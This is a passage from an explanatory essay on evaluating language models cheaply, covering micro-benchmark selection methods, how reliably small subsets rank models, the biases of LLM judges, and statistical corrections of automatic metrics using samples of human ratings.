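Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A subset that reproduces the full-set ranking of last year's models may still give a badly wrong score for a stronger model released today.

If the 100 instances are a random sample, the standard error describes the uncertainty for the full test set and for fresh samples, and the choice of instances doesn't depend on any model. Researchers have also developed methods for choosing instances, hoping that 100 well-chosen ones will be as informative as many more random ones. A very small subset used in place of a whole benchmark, whether random or chosen, is called a micro-benchmark.

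### Three ways to use past results

The methods start from a table of which past models answered which questions correctly. Public leaderboards provide such tables for hundreds of models. If every past model got two questions either both right or both wrong, there is little point in running a new model on both.

*Anchor Points* (2023) turns this idea into a method. Here is a simplified version with ten instances and four past models:

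| Instances | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 7 to 9 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | right | right |

1. Describe each instance by the past models' results on it.
2. Group instances with similar results into as many clusters as the subset should have members, in this case three.
3. Take the most central instance of each cluster as its anchor point.
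4. Run the new model on the anchor points only, multiply each result by the cluster's share of the test set, and add up the products.

If the new model gets the anchors of the first and last clusters right and the middle one wrong, its estimated accuracy is 0.6 + 0.1, or 70%.

The original method clusters questions by the probability that each model gave to the correct option, so it needs questions with a fixed list of answers. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) adapted it to right-or-wrong results and to scores between 0 and 1. They also pointed out a weakness of the method: questions can share a pattern of results by coincidence. Four past models can produce only 16 patterns of right and wrong, so unrelated questions will often land in the same cluster.

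Their preferred method uses item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for standardised exams. Each instance has a difficulty β and a number α for how strongly the result depends on ability, and each model has an ability θ. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(β − αθ))

With α = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on an instance of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. In the full version, α and θ are lists of numbers, so a model can be strong in one kind of question and weak in another. The method has five steps:

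1. Estimate α and β for every instance from the past models' results.
2. Cluster the instances by these values and take one from each cluster.
3. Run the new model on the chosen instances and find the θ that best explains its answers.
4. Use that θ to predict its chance of success on every instance it did not answer.
5. Average the real results and the predicted chances.

Maia Polo and colleagues then combine this estimate with a weighted average of the model's actual results on the anchor points. They give that average more weight when there are more anchor points, or when the IRT formula predicted past models poorly.

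Regression can do without choosing instances at all. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, drew 50 instances at random and fitted this formula to the past models, whose full-set scores they knew:

full-set score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅₀x₅₀

Each x is 1 if the model got that instance right and 0 if not. Ridge regression fits the weights b and keeps them small so that the formula does not overfit the past models. To score a new model, the researcher runs it on the 50 instances and puts its results into the formula.

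### The evidence in favour of small subsets

Large benchmarks are expensive to run. According to Maia Polo and colleagues, testing a single model on HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford, took over 4,000 GPU hours, or cost over $10,000 when the model was a paid service. Researchers often run the same benchmark many times while developing a model.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested their method on the results of 395 models from a public leaderboard, using three quarters of the models to choose instances and the rest to check the estimates. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, accuracy estimates based on 100 instances were off by about 2 points on average, and by no more than 4 points for every model except one very weak one. When they used the newest models for the check instead of a random quarter, the average error was 1.9 points.

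*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) reports that a procedure called Flash-HELM ranks models on HELM with a fraction of the computation and minimal loss of reliability. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) puts this saving at a factor of 100. As Maia Polo and colleagues describe the finding, the saving is possible mainly because the ranking requires HELM's variety of datasets but far fewer instances than each dataset contains.

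*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) searches for good subsets with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random subsets, keeps those that best predict full-set scores, combines and alters them, and repeats. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense with about 10,000 questions, every model ranked within 5% of its original place when 400 questions were used. With 50 questions, 95% of the models stayed within that limit. This is impressive, but on a list of 400 models, 5% is 20 places, so many neighbours could still have swapped.

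The same study compares its chosen subsets with random ones. With 50 instances from HellaSwag, the typical error of the predicted score was 2.3 points for the chosen subset and 2.6 for a random one, so a random subset did almost as well. With 500 instances from MMLU, the errors were 0.6 and 1.2 points. Choosing the instances helped much more there, since a random sample would need to be about four times as large to match the chosen subset.

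### Which pairs of models stay in order

An average error of 2 points is small for a single score, but two models often differ by less than that. If the errors for two models are independent and normally distributed, each error has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 3.5. The models must then be at least 3 points apart for the subset to rank them correctly 80% of the time. In practice, the errors may partly cancel because both models answer the same instances.

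Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured this directly. They sorted pairs of models by the difference between their full-set scores, in steps of half a point, and calculated for each step:

agreement = pairs that the subset puts in the full-set order / all pairs with that difference

Agreement rises with the difference between the models' scores, from close to 50% when the scores are nearly equal towards 100% when they are very different. Yauney and colleagues define the minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD) as the smallest difference that the subset ranks consistently, meaning with 80% agreement. An MDAD of 5 means that the subset correctly orders models 5 points apart about 80% of the time. This is a lower standard than statistical significance, because the subset only needs to put the better model ahead, by any margin.

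They tested four methods of choosing instances and two kinds of random sampling on MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder version), BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and GPQA (448 difficult science questions). In each of 50 trials, they used up to 300 models to choose the instances and other models to check the ranking.

With ten instances, no method consistently ranked models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Anchor Points did best with so few instances, but on BIG-Bench Hard it still needed a difference of 6 points, and tinyBenchmarks needed 16. On MMLU, the MDAD was 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks and 20 for a random sample. For MMLU-Pro, Yauney and colleagues give these figures from up to 100 trials:

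| MDAD in points | 50 instances | 100 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Anchor Points | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Choosing instances instead of sampling them at random helps most when the subset is very small. At 100 instances the advantage was 0.7 points, about as large as the uncertainty in the figures. At about 250 instances, random sampling was competitive with the other methods on the three larger benchmarks, and every method had an MDAD of 2 points or less.

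Yauney and colleagues suspect that Anchor Points does well with ten instances because it chooses them by how models' confidence varies together. Its scoring may also help, because it averages probabilities, which hardly ever tie. Scores based on ten right-or-wrong answers often tie, and a tie does not count as the right order. With 1,000 instances, however, Anchor Points did worst. Nearly half of its clusters then contained a single instance, while the largest tenth contained half of the test set, so a few anchor points had to represent many questions.

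Researchers often compare models of the same size. On MMLU-Pro, most of 32 instruction-trained models with 8 billion parameters scored between 27% and 40%. With subsets of 25 instances, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, and 51% of the model pairs differed by 5 points or less. Yauney and colleagues conclude that a subset of this size is unlikely to preserve these comparisons.

The subset orders these 51% of pairs correctly less than 80% of the time, but even random guessing would get half of them right. If the subset's accuracy on them is between 50% and 80%, its wrong orderings of these pairs make up between 10% and 26% of all comparisons, not 51%. With 1,000 instances, the MDAD of most methods fell to 2 points, but 21% of the pairs were no further apart than that.

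### A good correlation with many wrong neighbours

These results are consistent with the high rank correlations in studies that favour small subsets because, as in the tests of ROUGE, easy pairs account for most of the correlation. Suppose six models have full-set accuracies of 20, 21, 40, 41, 60 and 61. Of the 15 pairs, three are one point apart and twelve are at least 19 points apart. A small subset will almost always order the twelve wide pairs correctly. If it does so and orders the three close pairs at random, it gets 13.5 of the 15 right on average. Kendall's tau then averages 0.8, even though the subset is no better than chance at ranking the two models in each close pair.

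The correlation also changes when the models are closer together, even if the subset is equally good. With ten instances chosen by Anchor Points, tau was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and only 0.43 on GPQA, although the MDAD was about 6 points on both. Much of this difference is probably due to the spread of the models' accuracies, which ran from 25 to 75 on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21 to 45 on GPQA, so more pairs of models were close on GPQA.

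This also explains why even small subsets often identify the leading models, as *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* found. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the best one differed from two thirds of the others by more than the MDAD for 25 instances. For a model in the middle of the ranking, only one third of the differences were that large. A subset can therefore be large enough to pick a strong model from a mixed group but too small to show whether a new training method has improved a model by one point.

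A subset can rank two models correctly even when it estimates their scores inaccurately, because an error that both models share leaves their order unchanged. With 100 instances from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points estimated individual scores less accurately than random sampling but had a lower MDAD.

### Fresh instances of the same tasks

A method that chooses instances by past results might fit the peculiarities of one test set. To check this, Yauney and colleagues split every benchmark in half, chose a subset from one half and tested whether its ranking held on the other. When they chose instances from a benchmark as a whole, the MDAD rose by no more than half a point on the three larger benchmarks. It rose more on GPQA, which is unsurprising with only 224 questions in each half.

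With a separate subset for each subject within MMLU-Pro, the average MDAD rose by 1.07 points for tinyBenchmarks and 0.37 points for Anchor Points. It also rose by 1.18 points for random samples, which cannot be fitted to past results. Most of the increase must therefore come from ordinary differences between two sets of questions, so the methods of choosing instances do not seem to overfit much.

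Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) made a similar check in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, using 240 tasks in which an AI model works in a small team. They published 160 tasks and kept 80 private, and each of 19 models scored about the same on both sets.

In both studies, the fresh instances came from the same makers and had the same format as the old ones. Neither study is evidence that a ranking would hold under a more demanding check, such as a new version of the test with harder questions or questions from another source.

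### Models stronger than the ones used to choose the subset

Developers usually want to test a model that they hope is better than the existing ones. This is where predictions from past models are weakest. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each, and allowed every new model only 50 instances. In one experiment, they split the models at random into past and new ones. In another, the weakest half served as the past models and the strongest 30% as the new ones. The table gives the average error of the estimated full-set score in points for five of the methods:

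| Method | Models split at random | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression from a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the new models resembled the old ones, regression from a random sample did better than elaborate methods of choosing instances. Trying 10,000 random samples and keeping the best lowered the regression's error only from 2.9 to 2.7, so learning how the sample relates to the full-set score mattered far more than which instances were in it. The paper says that a plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many instances, but the average errors it reports contradict this. A plain average of 100 instances has an error of 3.3, which is higher than the 2.9 for regression from a random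 sample.

With stronger models, the regression's error rose to 13.6 points, three times the plain average's. Increasing the sample from 50 to 200 instances lowered the plain average's error to 2.0 points, but the regression's was still 11.1.

This probably follows from the formula. A model that answers all 50 instances correctly gets the score b₀ + b₁ + … + b₅₀, which need not be near 100%. Ridge regression keeps the weights small, which pulls predictions towards the average of the past models. If those models scored between 20% and 50%, the formula will tend to predict much less than 80% for a new model whose true score is 80%.

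If the formula underestimates all the new models by a similar amount, their ranking relative to each other can still be correct. But a comparison with an older model whose full-set score is known will be biased against the new models. For example, a new model with a true score of 80 but an estimated score of 66 will appear worse than an older model with a score of 70.

The exception in the table is a method that Zhang and colleagues adapted from statistics, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It keeps the plain average and uses past models only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

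estimate = average on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other instances − average prediction for the sample)

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) adjusts a new model's average score on a sample, using predictions of how the model would do on each instance in the full test set. Suppose the model gets 60% of the sampled instances right, and the predictions average 62% for the sample and 58% for the rest of a large test set. The predictions indicate that the sample is slightly easier than the rest, so AIPW subtracts the 4-point difference and estimates about 56%. If the predictions are too low by the same amount everywhere, the subtraction removes that error. AIPW was more accurate than the plain sample average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, even with stronger new models, but it reduced the error by only about 13%, and by about 2% with 200 instances.

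Maia Polo and colleagues were more optimistic because their method still worked for the newest models. The two findings are compatible because their test was probably easier. The newest quarter of the models on a public leaderboard probably includes many ordinary ones, whereas the harder test used only the weakest half to predict the strongest. In that harder test, the tinyBenchmarks estimate lost its advantage over the plain average but was still about as accurate.

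Estimates from a small sample can be less accurate for unusual models as well as for strong ones. Maia Polo and colleagues also tested 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance. The errors grew noticeably when they chose instances by clustering them according to models' right and wrong answers, and only slightly when they used IRT. They expect larger errors for a model that fails easy questions but answers hard ones, and recommend choosing new instances from time to time using results from newer models.

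### Answers that consist of text

Nearly all of this evidence concerns right-or-wrong scoring. Zhang and colleagues used only benchmarks scored by accuracy, and Yauney and colleagues tested methods designed for classification. *Anchor Points* leaves metrics such as BLEU to future work.

Part of the theory still applies to ROUGE-L if the sample is random. Such a sample puts two models in their full-set order at least 80% of the time if their scores are at least 0.84 standard errors apart. In the earlier example, the difference between two models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points. With that standard deviation, 100 instances are enough for a gap of 2.1 points, but the gap of a third of a point between the distillation methods AED and AKL would need about 4,000. Deutsch and colleagues also provide direct evidence, since their ROUGE rankings from two random sets of 100 news articles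 agreed on 80% to 90% of the pairs.

The closest evidence on chosen subsets comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 compares each model's answer with the same baseline model's. Maia Polo and colleagues used 100 of the instructions to estimate a model's average result to within about 2 points. However, they had results from only 100 models for this test, and the scores came from GPT-4's judgments rather than word overlap.

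Their way of handling fractional scores could be a problem for ROUGE-L. To use IRT, they turn every score into a pass or a fail, with a pass mark that makes the share of passes about equal to the average score. If the pass mark is 0.4, raising every answer from 0.31 to 0.39 still leaves every answer a fail. The IRT part of the estimate therefore loses the kind of small improvement that ROUGE-L comparisons usually report. The anchor points keep their original scores, so this loss doesn't affect the rest of the estimate.

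Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, studied a related problem. People can rate only some of the outputs in a test, so which ones should they rate? The researchers used an automatic metric, or the outputs themselves, to choose instances from translation contests and from SummEval, the set of rated news summaries. They then checked how closely the human ranking on the chosen instances matched the human ranking on all of them. The table gives the number of instances each method needed to do as well as 100 random ones:

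| Instances chosen because | Translations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The metric ranks the models as it does on the full set | 71 | 71 |
| The models' outputs differ most | 77 | 89 |
| The metric's scores differ most between models | 81 | 83 |
| The metric's scores are lowest | 85 | 74 |
| IRT rates them difficult and informative | 87 | 99.5 |

The best method saved about 29% of the ratings. According to the paper's abstract, 70% of the test data gives the same result as all of it, but these figures compare chosen instances with random ones, which supports only a weaker claim. The saving is still worthwhile when experts do the rating, though it is much smaller than the hundredfold reductions reported for HELM.

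The results for translation depend on a good metric. Zouhar and colleagues got them with MetricX-23, a language model trained on human ratings. When they instead used BLEU or chrF, which counts shared strings of characters, the chosen instances were no better than random ones and sometimes worse. They did not test ROUGE-L, but it also counts shared text, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

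Choosing instances by a metric can also hide the metric's mistakes. If a model has a weakness that the metric doesn't detect, the instances that would reveal it may never reach the human raters. Zouhar and colleagues advise against choosing the instances on which certain models scored lowest, because this is unfair to those models if they are also in the comparison, and because people take longer to rate difficult instances.

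### Other tasks

Within a single benchmark, a ranking from some subjects can carry over well to the rest. The BenTo method picks three subjects from MMLU, with 801 questions in total. Yauney and colleagues found that these questions predicted how models rank on the whole benchmark as well as 801 random questions did, with an MDAD of 1.5 points for both.

To study transfer between benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 published scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation where the scores were complete. They then hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions correctly ordered 83.8% of the pairs of models on the same benchmark, and 92.1% of the pairs at least 5 points apart. These are medians over benchmarks, so we can't calculate the exact accuracy for closer pairs from them, but it must be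 much lower.

Five well-chosen benchmarks, among them GPQA and MMLU-Pro, predicted the other scores with a typical error of about 4 points. That figure somewhat understates the error, because the researchers chose the five using the same scores they then predicted, and counted the error on those five as zero. In a stricter test on 27 models, they predicted each model's scores using some of its own scores and only the results of models released before it. The typical error was 4.8 points with five randomly chosen scores from the new model and 2.6 points with ten.

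A ranking on Super-NaturalInstructions carried over much less well. In *Self-Instruct*, the copy of GPT-3 trained on that collection had the best ROUGE-L on its test tasks, by almost 9 points, but the worst human ratings on the 252 practical instructions, so two of the three pairs of models changed order. Human raters also scored the copy trained on GPT-3's own instructions far higher than the one trained on the data behind T0. A 9-point lead over thousands of instances is not a sampling accident, and adding more instances from the same collection would not have revealed the problem.

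This is not a clean test of transfer because the metric changed along with the tasks. *REFINE-AF* also judged the 252 instructions unsuitable for automatic metrics and had its own researchers rate the answers.

The two studies also differ in how varied their models were, which may matter more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared models from many developers and of very different strength, and a model that is much more capable in general will tend to win on most tasks. The copies of GPT-3 shared the same base model and differed only in their training, so they differed much less in general ability. Among current models, Wu and colleagues likewise found that general capability predicted much of how well a model worked in a team, but that models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates. Distillation studies such as the one comparing AED with AKL train the same small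 model in several ways, so they resemble the GPT-3 comparison more than a leaderboard of models from different developers.

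## Better metrics, and correcting a cheap metric with a human sample

A researcher who wants to know which model people prefer needs either human ratings or a metric that matches human judgement more closely than ROUGE-L does. The two can be combined with a formula from survey statistics, which corrects a metric's scores for every answer using human ratings of a small sample.

### Metrics that compare meaning

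BERTScore takes in an output and a reference, like ROUGE-L, but compares words by meaning. A language model called BERT turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is close to 1 when the words mean nearly the same. The score again joins precision and recall in an F-score:

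- Precision P = average similarity of each output word to the closest reference word
- Recall R = average similarity of each reference word to the closest output word

"Elevation" therefore gets some credit against the reference "Relief", whereas ROUGE-L gives it 0. But when the false answer about the blood pressure drug is compared with its reference, "not" is still the only word without a close match, so that answer probably still scores higher than the faithful one. Extra words also still lower precision.

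BLEURT and COMET are language models trained to predict human ratings of a text. BLEURT computes a single score from an output and a reference. COMET, which was built for translation, also uses the original sentence. If raters marked down texts that dropped a "not", such a metric can learn to do the same, but it depends on the ratings it was trained on. Chaganty and colleagues reported in 2018 that the trained metrics of the time had trouble with systems outside their training data.

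An LLM judge receives a question, one or two answers and grading instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two common forms. The judge either picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, or it scores a single answer. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of models, but single scores may not reflect small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. A judge can recognise a correct answer in any wording and can grade without a reference, so a poor reference need not mislead it.

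### How well they agree with people

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares dozens of metrics on data from translation contests. One of its datasets has 14 English-to-German systems, or 91 pairs, with human scores for 1,315 inputs. The table gives the number of pairs that each metric ranked in the same order as the human scores did, calculated from the reported values of Kendall's tau. The last column gives the correlation, across single inputs, between the difference in two systems' metric scores and the difference in their human scores.

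| Metric | Pairs in the human order | Correlation on single inputs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 66 | 0.13 |
| BERTScore | 69 | 0.20 |
| BLEURT | 73 | 0.36 |
| COMET-22 | 73 | 0.42 |
| MetricX | 74 | 0.44 |

The trained metrics, including MetricX, are far better than BLEU on single inputs, but they order only seven or eight more pairs correctly because averaging over inputs already removes much of BLEU's chance error.

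LLM judges are not always better than other metrics. On Czech-to-Ukrainian translations, a judge called GEMBA, which saw no reference, had a correlation of 0.27 on single inputs, compared with 0.34 for COMET and 0.29 for the overlap metric chrF.

In the best-known result on open-ended answers, from 2023, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with the human verdict in only 68.3% of about 55,000 comparisons. Such figures depend heavily on which comparisons are included, so the lower figure does not mean that judges have got worse. If a quarter of the human verdicts were ties and the judge never declared one, its agreement could not exceed 75%. *BLEUBERI* left out all ties, so the 74.2% agreement it reports for BLEU does not make BLEU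 a better judge than GPT-5.2.

A judge's scores can also be less precise than its scale suggests. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its grades fell into only three distinct groups (1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 10), so a 9 did not reliably indicate a better answer than a 7.

### What LLM judges get wrong

Many LLM judges favour an answer because of its position. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred the second answer. In a test with a Llama judge and 120 comparisons, the ranking recovered 50% of the truly best candidates. Correcting for position raised this to 61%. Choosing the most informative comparisons without the correction raised it only to 51%, because it made the wrong ranking more precise. Doing both raised it to 82%.

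Judges also tend to give higher grades to longer answers, whereas ROUGE-L gives higher scores to shorter ones when references are short. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of this bias and of judges that miss factual errors, give higher grades to text from their own model, or raise a grade because a word such as "informative" was added to the answer.

Fang and colleagues then tested how a judge's preference for machine-written text varies with word overlap. They took 562 articles whose human summaries were 95 to 105 words long and had models write summaries of about 100 words, so length could hardly influence the result. Nine models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters chose between the human summary and a model's. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The researchers measured overlap as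 the average of two ROUGE and two BLEU scores. To get examples with high overlap, they also had models rephrase human summaries while keeping long phrases.

Every judge except the smallest preferred the model's summary more often when it overlapped less with the human one. A Mistral judge chose the model's summary less than 25% of the time once the overlap score passed 0.5. At high overlap, most judges chose a summary by its position.

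A fair judge would also show part of this pattern, because it would have little reason to prefer either of two nearly identical summaries. But if the judges only needed to see a difference, they should also have chosen the human summary more often as overlap fell, and they rarely chose it at any level of overlap. Nobody rated the model summaries in this study, so some may have been better than the human ones. Quality is a less convincing explanation when much larger judges also preferred the summaries of a model with only 1 billion parameters. Today's strongest models may judge better than these small ones.

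The bias matters when using a judge to check ROUGE-L. A model that writes like the human references scores higher on ROUGE-L but may score lower with the judge, so either could be wrong when their rankings differ.

### Which people the judge agrees with

Researchers usually validate a judge by its correlation with human ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested how much this correlation depends on who does the rating. SummEval has ratings of the same 1,600 news summaries from three experts and five crowd workers. Scores from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on which quality was rated, and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers' average ratings.

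The experts' own ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did, so a weak judge is unlikely to explain the poor correlation with the crowd. As judges from the same family grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, their average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while their correlation with the crowd stayed near zero. The crowd ratings were not random, since each worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four.

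The crowd workers' ratings looked reliable because they were consistent, but they varied mainly with the news article rather than with the system that wrote the summary. The system explained 18% to 34% of the variance in expert ratings but only about 1% in crowd ratings, no more than chance would produce. The crowd ratings were therefore useless for ranking the systems.

Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, and the result comes from one dataset and one family of judges. The experts also saw each other's scores before their second round, which probably raised their agreement. Even so, a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" is incomplete without a description of the humans and their instructions. The human sample in the method below needs the same description.

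### Using the sample to correct the metric

Suppose ROUGE-L averages 0.30 over all 10,000 of a model's answers. People then mark a random 200 of these answers as correct (1) or incorrect (0). Their average is 0.72, and ROUGE-L averages 0.32 on the same 200. The corrected estimate is

estimate = metric's full-set average + sample average of (human rating − metric score)

which gives 0.30 + (0.72 − 0.32) = 0.70. This is an estimate of the average human rating over all 10,000 answers. It is slightly below 0.72 because the sampled answers had higher ROUGE-L scores than the full set, which suggests that they were slightly better than average.

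The formula removes the metric's bias because the metric enters it twice with opposite signs. Averaged over many random samples, the metric's sample average equals its full-set average, so the two cancel and only the average human rating remains, however poor the metric is. AIPW uses the same idea to correct a small benchmark sample with predictions from past models.

To compare two models, the researcher uses the difference between their human ratings and the difference between their metric scores. In the earlier example, model A was truly 2 points better than B, but B's style put A 1 point behind on the metric. On a random sample, A's lead in human ratings exceeds its lead on the metric by 3 points on average. Adding this 3 to the metric difference of −1 gives the true lead of 2.

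The metric's error cancels only if the human-scored sample is random. Suppose the metric is too low by 0.05 on short answers, which make up 90% of the full set, and by 0.40 on open-ended answers, which make up the rest. The right correction is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.085. Averaging over a sample with equal numbers of each type would give 0.225, so with such a sample the researcher must calculate the correction for each type and weight it by that type's share of the full set.

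### How much human work the metric saves

Adding and subtracting a metric also adds its noise. If the metric is weak or uses a different scale from the ratings, it should have less influence, so the general formula includes a coefficient λ (lambda):

estimate = sample average of human ratings + λ × (metric's full-set average − metric's sample average)

With λ = 1 this is the earlier formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the metric. For any fixed λ the bias still cancels. Let σₕ and σₘ be the standard deviations of the human ratings and metric scores, r the correlation between them across single answers, and n the number of rated answers. If the full set is very large, its metric average has almost no chance error, and

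variance = (σₕ² − 2λrσₕσₘ + λ²σₘ²) / n

This is smallest when λ = rσₕ/σₘ. Putting that value into the formula gives

variance = σₕ² × (1 − r²) / n

Human ratings alone have a variance of σₕ²/n, so the metric reduces the variance by r², the squared correlation. The same share of human ratings becomes unnecessary:

| Correlation | Fall in variance | Ratings needed instead of 1,000 | Interval instead of ±4.9 points |
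|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 990 | ±4.9 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 | ±4.7 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 | ±4.2 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 360 | ±2.9 |

The choice of λ matters for weak metrics. If a metric has a correlation of 0.3 with human ratings and the same standard deviation, λ = 1 would make the variance of the estimate 40% larger than with human ratings alone.

A high system-level correlation does not reduce the number of human ratings needed. On MS MARCO, ROUGE-L has a correlation of 0.31 with human verdicts on individual answers from one system, which saves only about a tenth of the ratings. Chaganty and colleagues paid 40 cents to have one answer checked, so ROUGE-L would save about $38 of the $400 cost of 1,000 ratings.

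### From control variates to prediction-powered inference

This method is called control variates in simulation research, and Chaganty and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply it to language. They collected about 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers and found that existing metrics reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased method can guarantee a lower variance with the same metric and the same kind of ratings.

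Disagreement among raters also limits the saving. Let γ (gamma) be the variance between people who rate the same answer, divided by the variance between answers. If r is now the correlation with the average of many people's ratings, then

share of ratings saved = r² / (1 + γ)

For the correctness of answers on MS MARCO, γ was about 0.95. With γ = 1, even a perfect metric only halves the number of ratings needed, because estimating the average still depends on people's noisy judgements. Clearer tasks reduce this noise. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to edit a summary until it was good, instead of rating it from 1 to 3, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. But each edited summary cost 40 cents instead of 15, and the amount of editing is not quite the same as quality.

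Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with predictions from any machine-learning system in place of the metric. For averages, their method is the formula with λ = 1, which survey statisticians call the difference estimator. With n rated and N unrated answers, the 95% interval is

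estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (metric − rating) / n + variance of metric / N)

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) then added a way to estimate the best λ from the data, so that poor predictions would not make the result worse.

Gao and colleagues tested the tuned version on six translation datasets. They drew 20 to 200 inputs with human scores and 800 with only metric scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 95% intervals from GEMBA's scores alone were very narrow but contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

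The savings were again modest. On the English-to-German data, BLEU would save 1.3% of the human ratings, BERTScore 3.3%, BLEURT 10.2%, COMET-22 14.0% and MetricX 15.5%. One reason is that metrics correlate less with the difference between two systems' ratings (0.23 on average across all metrics on this dataset) than with a single system's ratings (0.33). It is still better to have people rate both systems on the same inputs, because using different inputs would have more than doubled the variance.

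### Limits of the correction

With few ratings, the estimate of λ is itself unreliable. *PPI++* promises intervals that "always improve" on human ratings alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that this guarantee holds only for large samples. For normally distributed scores, the method helps only if the correlation is above

1 / √(n − 2)

A metric with a correlation of 0.3 needs at least 14 ratings before it helps, and one with a correlation of 0.1 needs more than 102. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same ratings to choose λ and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. Estimating λ on one half of the ratings, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results corrects this, but splitting the ratings roughly doubles the number a weak metric needs.

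Significance tests have the same weakness. In Gao and colleagues' simulations with 20 ratings, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% gave false alarms up to 12.3% of the time. A permutation test that recalculated λ in every round kept the rate close to 5%.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no better than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with large samples. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller. This limits what laboratories can save by using an existing model to grade a better one.

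Public leaderboards often use earlier votes to choose the next pair of models to compare, but most versions of the correction assume that the choice does not depend on those votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for such leaderboards.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | What a clear lead can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
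| ROUGE-L | almost nothing | exact, with the same software and settings | closer wording to the references |
| BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET | low | exact, with the same model version | closer meaning, or a higher predicted rating |
| LLM judge | moderate | verdicts can change between runs and versions | preference of this judge under this prompt |
| Human sample | high | new raters give different numbers | preference of these raters |
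| Human sample plus metric | slightly less for the same precision | as for the human sample | preference of these raters |

The differences in repeatability can be large. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, one judge's probability of choosing a given answer was between 20% and 80% for 43% of the pairs, so a second run could easily reverse many of its verdicts. Human studies are hard to repeat and to extend. Arnal and colleagues warn that adding newer models to their test of business advice gets harder as they lose access to the original experts.

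For a published claim that one model gives better open-ended answers, a few hundred human ratings on a random sample are better evidence than any number of ROUGE-L scores. If a good judge or trained metric is available, using the ratings to correct its scores gives a slightly more precise estimate than the ratings alone. Correcting ROUGE-L scores this way is harmless with enough ratings, but the benefit is too small to justify much effort.

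ROUGE-L remains reasonable when there are few good ways to word an answer, as with names or air traffic instructions. It is also useful for checking whether a software update has changed a model's outputs, because it is fast and always gives the same text the same score. A developer with fifty versions of one model can use it to discard those whose scores collapse, provided that the developer then uses human judgments or a better metric to choose among the rest.
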